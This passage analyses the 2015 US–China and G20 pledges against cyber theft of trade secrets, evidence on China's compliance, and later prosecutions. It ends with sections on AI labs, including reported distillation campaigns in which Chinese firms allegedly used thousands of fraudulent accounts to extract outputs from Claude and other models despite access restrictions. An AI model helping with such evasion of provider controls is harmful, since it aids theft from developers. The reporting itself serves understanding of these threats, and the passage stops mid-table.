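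Any penalty would have to come from American law. Obama said at the press conference that he would use sanctions and other tools against cybercriminals "either retrospectively or prospectively", so the agreement gave no amnesty for earlier thefts. These sanctions would hit individuals and companies, not the Chinese government. According to Good Authority, they would probably do little to firms with little business in the United States, and other countries would be reluctant to join in. Rollins and colleagues reported that by mid-October the administration had not used the sanctions order against anyone.

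### The G20 text

On 16 November 2015, at the end of their summit in Antalya, Turkey, the G20 leaders extended the rule beyond the United States and China. *Cyber Sections of the Latest G20 Leaders' Communiqué* (Poplin, 2015) reproduces the paragraph in which they affirm that "no country should conduct or support" such theft. The description of the stolen material and the phrase about competitive advantage are the same as in the September agreement.

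The G20 text is broader than the US–China agreement in two ways. It applies to every country, including the large majority that were not at the summit, and it drops "knowingly", which makes it harder for a government to excuse its support for hackers by pleading ignorance. However, the G20 leaders wrote "should" where Obama and Xi had agreed on "will", so they stated how countries ought to behave without quite promising that their own governments would comply. They also set up no dialogue or hotline for complaints about theft.

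Paltiel, in *G20 Communiqué Agrees on Language to Not Conduct Cyber Economic Espionage*, notes that the text is not legally binding but may help a country justify its response to a theft. For instance, if Canada sanctioned a foreign company for using stolen designs, it could cite a rule that the company's own government had endorsed. The text is also weak as a political promise. *The 2015 G20 Antalya Summit Commitments* (Bracht, 2015), compiled for the University of Toronto's G20 Research Group, lists 113 commitments but leaves out the sentence on theft. It does include two other sentences from the same paragraph, in which the leaders commit themselves to bridging the digital divide and to helping everyone use technology securely.

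The paragraph also calls on states to respect freedom from "unlawful and arbitrary interference of privacy". Poplin reports that some commentators found this largely meaningless, because many G20 members treat their own surveillance as lawful. Poplin thought these commentators had missed the paragraph's main purpose, which was to deal with commercial espionage, particularly by China, while leaving room for legitimate intelligence work. The leaders affirmed in the same paragraph that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace, but they did not affirm that stealing trade secrets breaks it.

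### China's pledges to other countries

Britain got its own promise from China before the G20 met. In the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *UK-China Joint Statement 2015* (2015), published on 22 October during Xi's visit to London, the two countries agreed not to conduct or support cyber-enabled theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantage". The following June, in the UK Government's *China-UK High Level Security Dialogue* (2016), they changed the wording to "commercial advantage". They also agreed to set up a way to escalate unresolved problems, and to monitor progress regularly.

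Australia followed on 21 April 2017, when it and China renounced theft "with the intent of obtaining competitive advantage" (Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *High-Level Security Dialogue with China*, 2017). Canada and China agreed on almost exactly the American wording on 22 June 2017, in a statement released by the Prime Minister of Canada (2017).

| Date | Parties | Must support be "knowing"? | Forbidden purpose |
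|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2015 | United States and China | Yes | Competitive advantages for companies or commercial sectors |
| 22 October 2015 | Britain and China | No | Providing competitive advantage |
| 16 November 2015 | G20 | No | Competitive advantages for companies or commercial sectors |
| 13 June 2016 | Britain and China | No | Providing commercial advantage |
| 21 April 2017 | Australia and China | No | Obtaining competitive advantage |
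| 22 June 2017 | Canada and China | Yes | Competitive advantages for companies or commercial sectors |

The British and Australian texts don't specify who must gain the advantage. Under the American wording, a state that hacks a foreign mining company to get a better price for its treasury can argue that it wasn't helping any company. That argument is weaker under the Australian text, because a state can "obtain" an advantage for itself. British law allows spying for the country's economic well-being, which is somewhat at odds with a promise not to seek commercial advantage. Perhaps the drafters only wanted a shorter sentence, but a government could cite the wording to hold China to the broader meaning.

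Germany's progress was slower. Chancellor Angela Merkel said in Beijing on 29 October 2015 that she wanted an agreement like the American and British ones "very quickly" and that China had agreed (Carrier Management, 2015). The German ambassador, Michael Clauss, hoped it would be signed in the first half of 2016 and would include data security, according to the South China Morning Post's *Handshake to end the hacking*. In June 2016 the two governments issued a joint statement with a passage on cooperation against "malicious cyber activities". The Society for Threatened Peoples' *German-Chinese government consultations are nothing but symbolic politics* (2016) criticised the passage as part of a vague and non-binding document.

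They also agreed to hold regular consultations on cyber issues, but the following year Clauss complained that none had taken place and blamed a lack of Chinese sincerity. China's foreign ministry replied that it had repeatedly invited a German delegation, China Daily reported. The consultations began in May 2018. The passage on these talks in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint declaration from the fifth German-Chinese intergovernmental consultations* (2018) lists trade-secret violations as one subject for discussion, which is a much weaker commitment than a promise not to steal trade secrets.

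### Why the rule is not on the UN list

In July 2015, two months before Xi's visit, the United Nations published a report by government experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China. It lists 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, such as not damaging each other's critical infrastructure or attacking the teams that respond to computer emergencies. None of the norms covers stealing trade secrets for companies.

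The United States had wanted such a rule. In a speech in Seoul that May, Secretary of State John Kerry proposed five norms, including one that no country should conduct or support cyber-enabled theft of business secrets for commercial gain. The experts' report contains versions of the other four.

The experts met in private and did not explain the omission, but it was probably because they worked by consensus. The Chinese expert could block any norm, and China had not yet accepted the American distinction. It may also have mattered that the group reported to the UN committee on disarmament and international security, where a government could easily say that stolen solar-panel designs were a matter for trade officials. Many of the governments involved also spied on one another and had little wish to negotiate about it two years after the Snowden disclosures, since a ban on one kind of spying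 would have raised questions about the rest.

In September 2015 the US and Chinese presidents welcomed the UN experts' report, and the G20 leaders did the same in November. But neither the presidents nor the G20 added the rule against commercial cyber theft to the UN's list of norms, so most countries outside the G20 have never endorsed that rule.

### Did China accept the distinction?

Rollins and colleagues wrote that the September agreement "appeared to signal" that China accepted the American distinction for the first time. China's later pledges support this reading, because it made similar promises to Britain, Australia and Canada, which weren't threatening it with sanctions. The promises to Australia and Canada came more than a year after the Washington summit. According to The Himalayan Times' *China, Canada vow not to conduct cyberattacks on private sector*, a Canadian official told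 the Globe and Mail that Beijing would not even have discussed such a pledge three or four years earlier. Public Policy Forum's *Consultative on China Session 2* (2018) likewise dates China's willingness to make such commitments to the period after the G20 statement.

Sceptics could say that Xi made the promise to avoid sanctions during a state visit. The timing fits, and Segal lists the hints of sanctions and the indictment of the army officers among the pressures on China. The promise was also easy to make, because China had always denied stealing secrets for its companies and no inspectors would check whether it complied.

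The sanctions probably explain why China agreed in September 2015 and not earlier, but they don't explain why it kept repeating the promise. It may have done so because the distinction was useful to China too. China gave up only a kind of spying that it denied doing, and the United States did not ask it to stop stealing files like those of the Office of Personnel Management. China also kept its own broad idea of national security, so it could accept the American wording and still classify many thefts differently.

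Brookings also described how China might copy American practice exactly. Its agencies would keep breaking into American companies but say they were gathering economic data and looking for bribery, as Woolsey had said of American spying in Europe. If they did not share what they found with Chinese companies, China would be honouring the agreement, though American companies might be broken into as often as before.

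## Whether the 2015 commitments were kept

Showing that China broke its promise requires evidence that the Chinese government was behind a theft and intended it to help companies. For two years, outsiders had little more than counts of break-ins, which can't establish either point.

### The fall in break-ins

In the earliest report, published on 19 October 2015, the American security company CrowdStrike wrote that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven of its customers, five technology companies and two drug makers. The first attempt came on 26 September, the day after Obama and Xi announced the deal. CrowdStrike said its software had blocked the hackers before they took anything, so it could only infer what they were after.

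Eight months later, a much larger study, FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), suggested the opposite. FireEye was the security company that had bought Mandiant, whose 2013 report exposed the Chinese army's Unit 61398. It reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It found that they had made 262 compromises, meaning successful remote entries into a victim's network, between early 2013 and mid-2016. Of these, 182 were in the United States and the other 80 were in 25 countries. One victim was a private Chinese conglomerate.

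FireEye also plotted how many compromises were active each month. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. FireEye seems to have counted each intrusion in every month it lasted, which would explain how one month could exceed 70 when the total for more than three years was 262. The number of groups also fell. FireEye had tracked 60 to 70 in 2013, and between September 2015 and June 2016 it saw 13 enter corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan.

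A Reuters story carried by Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), reported that China appeared to be keeping its pledge. FireEye was more cautious because the decline in its data began in mid-2014, more than a year before the deal. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*, a later article on the same data, reports just over 30 active operations in early 2015, about two dozen shortly before the agreement, and a handful after it. On those figures, compromises fell by about 65 between April 2014 and May 2016, and roughly 45 of that drop came before the presidents met.

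Proportionally, though, activity fell faster after the deal. It dropped by about two-thirds in the 17 months before the deal and by about four-fifths in the eight months after it, so the deal may have sped up a decline that something else had started. Some of the apparent acceleration is probably due to delays in detection. Victims often discover intruders months late, and Unit 61398 had stayed in networks for nearly a year on average. A break-in from March 2016 that the company noticed in the autumn couldn't appear in a report published in June.

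### What else could explain it

The indictment of the five army officers best fits the timing of the decline, which began within weeks of the charges in May 2014. That summer American prosecutors also charged Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, over the theft of data on Boeing's C-17 transport plane and two fighter jets. He pleaded guilty in March 2016. Public exposure alone seems a weaker explanation, because Mandiant published its report in February 2013 and activity was still very high fourteen months later.

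FireEye also attributed the decline partly to changes inside China. Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which began soon after he took power in late 2012, discouraged officials and officers from using state resources for private work, which could include hacking for a friendly company. At the end of 2015 he put the army's hackers under a new command, the Strategic Support Force. This reorganization came too late to start the decline but may have deepened it.

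The deal is hard to separate from some of these causes, because the indictment and the threat of sanctions were part of the same American campaign that produced it. Washington could therefore take some credit for the decline even if China's promise itself did little. The geography of the decline suggests broader causes than the promise. FireEye measured it across the United States and 25 other countries together, including Switzerland and Norway, which are outside the G20 and had no pledge of their own from China. This evidence is only suggestive, because FireEye did not publish a separate trend for each country.

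Hackers may also have become better at hiding, leaving fewer traces for companies like FireEye to count. The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* quoted experts who thought the hackers were changing their methods rather than giving up. Recorded Future (2023), another security company, later described a long shift towards stealth in Chinese operations, which it attributed to army restructuring and repeated exposure by governments and researchers. But hackers would have had to become vastly better at hiding in two years to explain a fall of more than 90%, and FireEye found no coordinated change of tactics. One group kept breaking into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016 without changing its tools.

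FireEye could see only its own customers and the networks its products monitored, and other sources gave a different impression. The Cipher Brief's *Trust but Verify* cites an FBI figure, reported by CNN, of a 53% rise in economic espionage by hacking between 2014 and 2015. Most of that period came before the deal, and such figures can rise simply because more companies contact the FBI.

The cases FireEye saw after the deal were also ambiguous. It listed ten, running into May 2016. In one, hackers who had broken into an American technology company had begun packaging files on navigation software. In another, hackers had prepared to take a European consulting firm's files about technology used in American military projects. Three groups broke into four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals for them. FireEye did not see trade secrets leave the network in any of the ten cases,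 though in some the hackers had clearly prepared to take them. It also admitted that navigation technology could be as useful to an army as to a manufacturer, and that nobody could confidently classify such a theft without seeing how the thief used the data.

There has been little academic work on the deal's effect. In *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Chua (2017) tested that effect in two ways. He compared the number of attacks before and after the deal, using data from FireEye and from Hackmageddon, a public log of cyberattacks. He then scored incidents on criteria such as severity and invasiveness, adapting a method lawyers devised for deciding when a cyberattack counts as a use of force. He concluded that the agreement was probably not a "watershed moment" but significantly accelerated a decline already under way.

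That reading of the evidence is sensible, but the thesis relies on the same FireEye numbers and has no comparison group. A stronger test would compare the fall in break-ins between countries that had a pledge from China and countries that didn't, or between toy makers and defence contractors, which the pledge left China much freer to spy on.

### A sealed indictment and a renewed promise

In September 2017 American prosecutors obtained a sealed indictment against three men at Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou. On 4 October American and Chinese ministers met in Washington and said they would continue to implement the 2015 consensus. The Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* records this commitment and repeats the promise on theft in full. The Trump administration therefore renewed Obama's deal while its prosecutors had evidence of a theft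 committed after the deal began.

American officials were uneasy by then. Segal (2017), in *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations*, described an unofficial meeting that November at which the American side gave what he took to be a mild warning about "backsliding". He wrote that the news had been good until the previous month, but Chinese hackers now seemed to be targeting technologies with both civil and military uses, which the agreement might not cover. The Americans asked China to respect the spirit of the deal as well as its letter, which suggests that the letter allowed much of what China was doing.

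Prosecutors unsealed the Boyusec charges on 27 November. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Three Chinese Hackers Who Work At Internet Security Firm* describes three victims. Around 2011 the hackers set a prominent employee's email account at Moody's Analytics to forward messages to them, and in 2013 and 2014 they read the employee's economic analysis. In 2015 they took about 407 gigabytes of business data from Siemens. Between December 2015 and March 2016, after the deal, they took at least 275 megabytes from Trimble, an American company developing more accurate satellite positioning for mobile phones. Prosecutors said the Trimble files would have saved a competitor millions of dollars in research.

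The Trimble theft is one of the best candidates for a breach, because the product was commercial and the timing is clear. But prosecutors did not identify any competitor that received the files. They also charged the men with conspiring to steal trade secrets under section 1832, the commercial offence, rather than with economic espionage to benefit a foreign government. Fox Business' *U.S. Indicts Three Chinese For Alleged Cyberattacks on Moody's, Siemens* pointed out that prosecutors did not state in the indictment whether the defendants had any connection with the Chinese government. Researchers believed that Boyusec worked for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. If they were right, the government may well have broken its promise, although prosecutors charged the three men as private hackers.

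The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* (April 2018) reviewed the public record and found fairly little evidence of intrusions that clearly broke the agreement as written. It suggested that the word "knowingly" in the agreement might have encouraged China to use contractors, whose work its officials could more easily disown. It still described China's compliance as incomplete at best.

### Tariffs and the charge of breach

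The US Trade Representative considered the question under a different legal test. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows retaliation against foreign practices that are unreasonable and burden American commerce. In March 2018, after a seven-month investigation, the Trade Representative found that four Chinese practices met this standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Tricks of the Trade* describes the fourth as intruding into American networks to get valuable business information.

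The president's memorandum on the findings, in the Federal Register (2018), says that China conducts and supports such intrusions, and that they serve its scientific progress, "military modernization, and economic development". The 2015 understanding treats helping the army very differently from helping companies, but the Trade Representative didn't have to separate the two for the Section 301 finding, or show that any company had received a stolen file.

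The full report gave one example of a company requesting stolen secrets and receiving them. It said that CNOOC, a state-owned oil company, had asked Chinese intelligence services for information on American oil and gas companies and had used what it got in negotiations. This is about the clearest official account of such a case, but the episode predates the 2015 deal, and the account rests on American intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

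Trump responded to the findings with tariffs to punish all four practices at once. According to Asia Times, White House trade adviser Peter Navarro told reporters that the estimate of harm behind the tariffs did not include cyber theft. China therefore had no particular reason to expect lower tariffs if it hacked fewer companies.

Faesen, Sweijs and colleagues (2020) take this argument further in *Responding to Chinese Economic Espionage*. They think China kept the deal for a time because it wanted better relations, and that theft resurged when relations soured and the trade war left China with little to gain from restraint. The tariffs can't have started the resurgence, because Segal heard the warning about backsliding eight months before the first of them took effect, but they may have removed a reason for China to stop it.

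American agencies gave different accounts of how serious Chinese cyber theft was in 2018. In August, The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work?* (2018) discussed a US counterintelligence report implying that the deal might have worked much as intended. In November, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*, the Trade Representative said that theft had increased in "frequency and sophistication" since March. Its evidence included figures from private security companies. Theft could have risen during that period and still been below its 2014 level. The two agencies also had different jobs, and the Trade Representative published its update ten days before Trump was due to meet Xi about the tariffs.

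The clearest official accusation came on 20 December 2018, when the Justice Department charged two members of a group that researchers call APT10 and said the pair had worked with the Tianjin office of the Ministry of State Security. In a campaign that began around 2006, the group took hundreds of gigabytes of data from more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. From about 2014 it also broke into companies that run other companies' computer systems, which gave it a way into their clients in at least a dozen countries. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the hacking violated China's 2015 commitment.

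Britain said the hacking went against China's promise to Britain and the G20 text, and Australia called on China to uphold its commitments. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of fabricating facts and said the Chinese government had never taken part in stealing commercial secrets or supported anyone who did.

Rosenstein's accusation went further than the indictment, which charged the men with conspiring to hack computers and commit fraud, and with identity theft, but not with economic espionage or theft of trade secrets. APT10's victims included NASA and the US Navy, from which it took personal data on more than 100,000 people. The Strategist had already judged that some of the group's break-ins targeted industries in China's five-year plan or seemed designed to help Chinese companies, while others looked like ordinary intelligence work.

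### Six cases and the missing customers

In the main American indictments between 2017 and 2021, prosecutors often describe the stolen files in detail but say little about who used them.

| Charges made public | What prosecutors said the hackers took or sought | Period | Company said to have gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyusec, November 2017 | Satellite-positioning designs, business data, an employee's emails | 2011–2017 | None named |
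| Jiangsu intelligence officers and hackers, October 2018 | Data on a jet engine for airliners | 2010–May 2015 | None named, but a state-owned company was developing a similar engine |
| APT10, December 2018 | Data from technology companies, and access to IT providers' clients | 2006–2018 | None named |
| Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, July 2020 | Source code, engineering designs and drug research; they also probed companies working on Covid vaccines | 2009–2020 | None named |
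| APT41, September 2020 | Source code and business data from over 100 organisations, and video-game currency | About 2014–2020 | None in China named |
| Hainan intelligence officers, July 2021 | Data on submersibles, chemicals, aircraft servicing and gene sequencing | 2011–2018 | State-owned companies seeking foreign contracts, none named |

The jet-engine case comes closest to identifying who the stolen information was for. *Socio-Technical Root Cause Analysis of Cyber-enabled Theft of the U.S. Intellectual Property* (2021) lists a hacking campaign between 2010 and 2015 to help build the C919, China's first large modern airliner. Because the engine was for a commercial plane, the hacking would be difficult to justify on military grounds. But the hacking described in the indictment stopped in May 2015, four months before Xi made his promise.

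Li and Dong worked partly for themselves and partly for the Ministry of State Security, and once tried to extort money from a victim by threatening to publish its source code. Members of APT41 similarly made money from stolen video-game currency. If an intelligence service protects a hacker because he is useful and doesn't ask what else he does, it might not be "knowingly" supporting such thefts.

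The Hainan case is stronger than most. Prosecutors charged economic espionage and said one aim was to help state-owned companies win contracts abroad, such as contracts to build high-speed railways. That is clearly a competitive advantage, and some of the hacking took place after 2015. Prosecutors did not specify in the indictment which company won which contract with stolen information.

All the officers charged in 2014 belonged to the army. When prosecutors alleged a state link in later cases, it was nearly always to the Ministry of State Security, which suggests that some of the work moved from the army to civilian intelligence and its contractors. In February 2024 an unknown person leaked internal files from i-Soon, a contractor that sold hacked data. Its customers were mostly police and state security offices. The files show that the government bought stolen data, but not how it used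 the data.

In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, the economists Kao and Tadepalli (2025) collected 164 publicly known attempts by insiders and hackers to steal proprietary information from companies, and attributed 79% of them to China. In most cases, they too could not identify the company behind the theft, often because the thief had worked for a university or government agency, or planned to start a business.

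They did find that after a successful theft, a victim's revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years compared with other firms in its industry. Failed attempts had no such effect, which makes it more likely that the thefts caused the losses. American exports in targeted industries fell by 60% over a decade, which looks too large a drop for spying alone to explain. Chinese exports in the same industries showed no net gain.

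This last result fits poorly with the view that China's spying gives its companies a large advantage. Perhaps the companies couldn't make good use of what they received, or perhaps the army got the benefits, since 88% of the targeted industries made products with possible military uses, compared with 47% of industries overall. Kao and Tadepalli did not test whether the 2015 deal changed anything. They also warn that undetected thefts may be quite different from those in their data.

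### The joint statements of July 2021

The United States published the Hainan charges on 19 July 2021 as part of the largest joint protest so far. The European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and NATO issued statements that day, mainly about a campaign that had compromised Microsoft email servers at tens of thousands of organisations earlier that year.

The statements were issued together but differed in how directly they blamed the Chinese government. The United States and Britain blamed the Ministry of State Security or hackers linked to it. The European Union said the activity, including theft of intellectual property, was conducted from Chinese territory, but did not directly accuse the government of ordering it. NATO noted its members' statements and asked all states to keep their commitments. Australia specifically reminded China of its G20 and bilateral promises.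 Lisa Monaco, the American deputy attorney general, said China was flagrantly disregarding its commitments.

Most of the email campaign is hard to describe as commercial espionage. The hackers broke into tens of thousands of servers, exposing law firms, schools and town councils as well as manufacturers, and the governments did not say that they had passed business secrets to Chinese companies. The governments objected more to the operation's recklessness, since it left back doors that ordinary criminals could use. China's foreign ministry replied that the allies had ganged up on China without evidence and that the United States was the world's largest source of cyberattacks.

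### The Australian count

The most often cited figures for a rise in commercial espionage since the deal come from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, but they vary between publications. The Strategist's *State-sponsored economic cyber espionage for commercial purposes on the rise* says that this espionage dipped after 2015 and then tripled between 2017 and 2022. *Combatting the Threat of Cyber-Enabled IP Theft* (Priyandita, Prakash and Hogeveen, 2023) says that it quadrupled between 2015 and 2022. *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes* (Priyandita and Hogeveen, 2025) says that theft quadrupled between 2015 and 2023, but also that an earlier ASPI report had found a tripling since 2015.

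The count comes from the Cyber Operations Tracker of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. The tracker lists publicly known incidents that researchers or governments have blamed on a state. Priyandita and colleagues found more than 300 incidents since 2009, including about 40 between 2014 and 2016 and more than 100 since 2020.

These totals include every state and motive, so they count Russian operations against ministries along with Chinese theft from manufacturers. Priyandita and colleagues say that over 80% of the incidents were espionage, and that only 20–30% of espionage operations since 2020 hit companies or universities. If the tracker held about 100 incidents for that period, perhaps 16 to 24 were espionage against a company or university. Even these weren't necessarily commercial, because a spy may hack a university to read a dissident's email. The Strategist's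 article acknowledges that not all the cases are likely to be economic espionage.

The tracker's counts also depend on when thefts become public. CFR's *Indictment of APT 3 threat actors* (2017), its entry for Boyusec, is dated November 2017, the month of the charges, although the hacking began around 2011. Sorting entries by that date counts old thefts in later years. Governments and security companies have also become much more willing to accuse states in public, which would raise the total even if the number of thefts stayed the same.

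ASPI says that secrecy makes the true numbers higher than the public ones. That is surely right, but it was equally true in 2014, so it doesn't show how the numbers have changed. The US State Department funded the 2025 report, which ASPI describes as independent. Southeast Asia's share of recorded incidents rose from 3.6% in 2014 to 15.4% in 2020. The count is reasonable evidence that states still hack companies often and in more countries than before, but poor evidence that spying on behalf of companies has tripled or quadrupled.

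### China's own charges, and Trump's answer

On 18 December 2024 China's national cyber emergency centre, CNCERT, said that a suspected American intelligence agency had stolen trade secrets from two Chinese organisations, an offence of which Washington had long accused China. According to CNCERT, the attackers used a software update to infect more than 270 computers at an institute that designs advanced materials, and entered a large smart energy and digital technology company through a flaw in its Microsoft email server. CNCERT published technical reports on both cases in January 2025.

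In April 2025 it added a third case, a large supplier of commercial encryption products. It said the attackers had copied customer records, contract records and several gigabytes of source code in 2024.

CNCERT, like most American prosecutors, named no company that received the secrets. Its evidence about the culprit was also thin and relied on details such as the hours when the attackers were active. The charges are still plausible, because the Snowden documents had shown the NSA copying Huawei's source code, and any signals-intelligence agency would like to know how Chinese encryption products work and who buys them. Under the competitive-advantage test, such an operation would be national-security espionage unless the United States had meant to help an American company.

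China described all three cases as theft of commercial secrets without applying that test, which fits its older view that the kind of information taken determines whether spying is acceptable. If it applied the same standard to its own agencies, it would have to condemn a great deal of Chinese hacking, but its officials avoid this by denying that the hacking happened.

In a Fox News interview broadcast on 29 June 2025, Maria Bartiromo listed Chinese misdeeds to Trump, including hacking American telephone networks and stealing intellectual property. Trump asked whether she thought the United States didn't do the same to China, said that it did, and called the world a nasty place. The United States regards reading telephone traffic as ordinary espionage, but it had said that it never stole for companies. Trump's answer covered both, though he probably didn't mean to announce that American agencies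 steal for American companies, and he did not change the executive order that forbids it. Still, Chinese diplomats can now quote an American president when they say that the two countries behave alike.

### At the United Nations and the G20

The UN has never added the rule to its list of 11 voluntary norms. An open-ended working group, in which every member state could take part, discussed security in cyberspace from 2021 until July 2025. Its final report reaffirmed the 11 norms without adding a ban on theft to benefit companies. The group also agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which began work in 2026 with the same list.

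The countries that care most about the ban probably had mixed feelings about proposing it there. Western governments generally wanted states to carry out the existing norms, while Russia and others pressed for new rules and eventually for a treaty. Reopening the list of norms to add trade secrets would have invited proposals that Washington disliked much more than the omission.

Smaller groups were more willing to endorse the ban on commercial cyber espionage. In April 2017 the foreign ministers of the G7, a club of rich democracies, met in Lucca, Italy, and listed the ban alongside the 11 UN norms as a twelfth. The Paris Call of November 2018, a French declaration on conduct in cyberspace, also included it, and the United States signed in 2021. China is not a member of the G7 and has not signed the Paris Call.

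The G20 has mostly not revisited its 2015 commitment. The Strategist's *Combating the cyber heists that are costing the global economy* said in 2023 that the G20 had not discussed the problem since the Antalya summit. Priyandita and colleagues asked India, which held the presidency that year, to put it back on the agenda and have the leaders reaffirm the 2015 paragraph. The leaders' declarations from New Delhi in September 2023, Rio de Janeiro in 2024 and Johannesburg in 2025 do not repeat the commitment. According to Priyandita and Hogeveen, Indonesia, India and Brazil all kept the subject off the agenda during their presidencies. The United States holds the presidency in 2026, and its summit in Miami is due in mid-December.

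The three governments may have avoided the subject because it looked like a dispute between the United States and China. Priyandita and Hogeveen found that most countries in South Asia, Southeast Asia and Latin America don't treat the theft of innovations as a major cyber threat, although Malaysia had recognised the danger as early as 2006. Many worry more about ransomware, which shuts down hospitals and ports immediately, than about the theft of designs, which may not affect sales for years.

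### The norm in late 2026

Neither China nor the United States has renounced the 2015 understanding, and no G20 member has withdrawn from the Antalya text. Governments that accuse China still cite these promises, and China still says it has kept them. Carnegie Endowment (2021) argued that the norm's strength and legitimacy depend on American and Chinese adherence. By that standard the norm is weak, though China's denials at least imply that stealing for companies would be wrong.

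Public evidence suggests that China has probably broken its promise at times, and the Trimble theft and the Hainan group's work for state-owned companies are among the better examples. But break-ins fell steeply for two or three years, and the evidence doesn't show that China ignored the promise from the start. The evidence is weakest on whether stolen files were passed to Chinese competitors and used, because nobody has published a case from after September 2015 that traces a file from a hacked company, through a Chinese agency, to a named Chinese competitor.

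Enforcement has been occasional. The European Union froze the assets of two APT10 members and their employer in July 2020, among its first sanctions for cyberattacks. In the United States, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 lets the president sanction those who benefit from stolen trade secrets. Priyandita and Hogeveen wrote in early 2025 that only the United States had been willing to prosecute foreign hackers for commercial theft, and that it had not managed to extradite those it charged. In July 2025, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese engineer, in Milan at America's request. American prosecutors accuse him of hacking universities in 2020 to steal Covid research. They say he reported to officers of the Shanghai state security bureau, and they do not name a drug company as the customer.

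## How private AI labs became a national-security matter

### A breach at OpenAI and an engineer at Google

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, discussed its technology. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* reports that the hacker stole details from those discussions but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024.

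According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024), the executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. An ordinary internet company would give the same reasons, but they don't account for the value of what the hacker had read. A private thief can sell notes on model design to a government, and the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to identify the thief. Some employees did fear that a government like China's could steal the company's technology, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*.

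American prosecutors took the opposite approach with Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. Ding copied thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train its models, and uploaded them to a personal cloud account while secretly working with two companies in China. In March 2024 prosecutors charged him under the Economic Espionage Act with theft of trade secrets. In February 2025 they added charges of economic espionage, which require proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

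In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of each offence, after deliberating for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors said in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* that he stole the secrets for the benefit of the People's Republic of China.

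The judge, Vince Chhabria, had written that it seemed "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit China rather than himself, PYMNTS reports. He still let the espionage charge proceed, because of a company memo about winning Chinese public universities and local governments as partners. He had also ruled that the offence requires neither a government sponsor nor a handover of secrets, according to Courthouse News.

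On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He said that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to belong to the government, and that the evidence only suggested that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his convictions.

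In the hacking cases brought since 2015, prosecutors usually alleged a link to Chinese intelligence but couldn't name a company that had used the files. In Ding's case, they could name the company, because he had founded it, but they couldn't prove that he stole for a state. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* concluded that a serious but ordinary theft case remained.

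On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese firms: Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology; MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had given it seed money; and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the finding that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets. The wording follows the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which doesn't require proof that a government had any part in the theft.

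### The distillation advisory of September 2026

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another so that the first acquires some of the second's abilities. A company might put a million programming questions to Claude, the model made by the American lab Anthropic, and train its own model to give similar answers, without ever seeing Claude's weights or code. Labs often distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. But the leading American labs forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, and they restrict access from China.

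In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of getting around these rules. It said they had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, took up the complaint in a memorandum accusing entities in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He warned that the resulting models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

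The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal agency that helps companies and civilian government offices defend their networks. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the three agencies accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models in millions of requests since at least late 2024.

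| Company | What the agencies say it extracted | Period given |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reasoning, writing, legal and agent skills from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, to train its V3 and R1 models | Late 2024 to mid-2025 |
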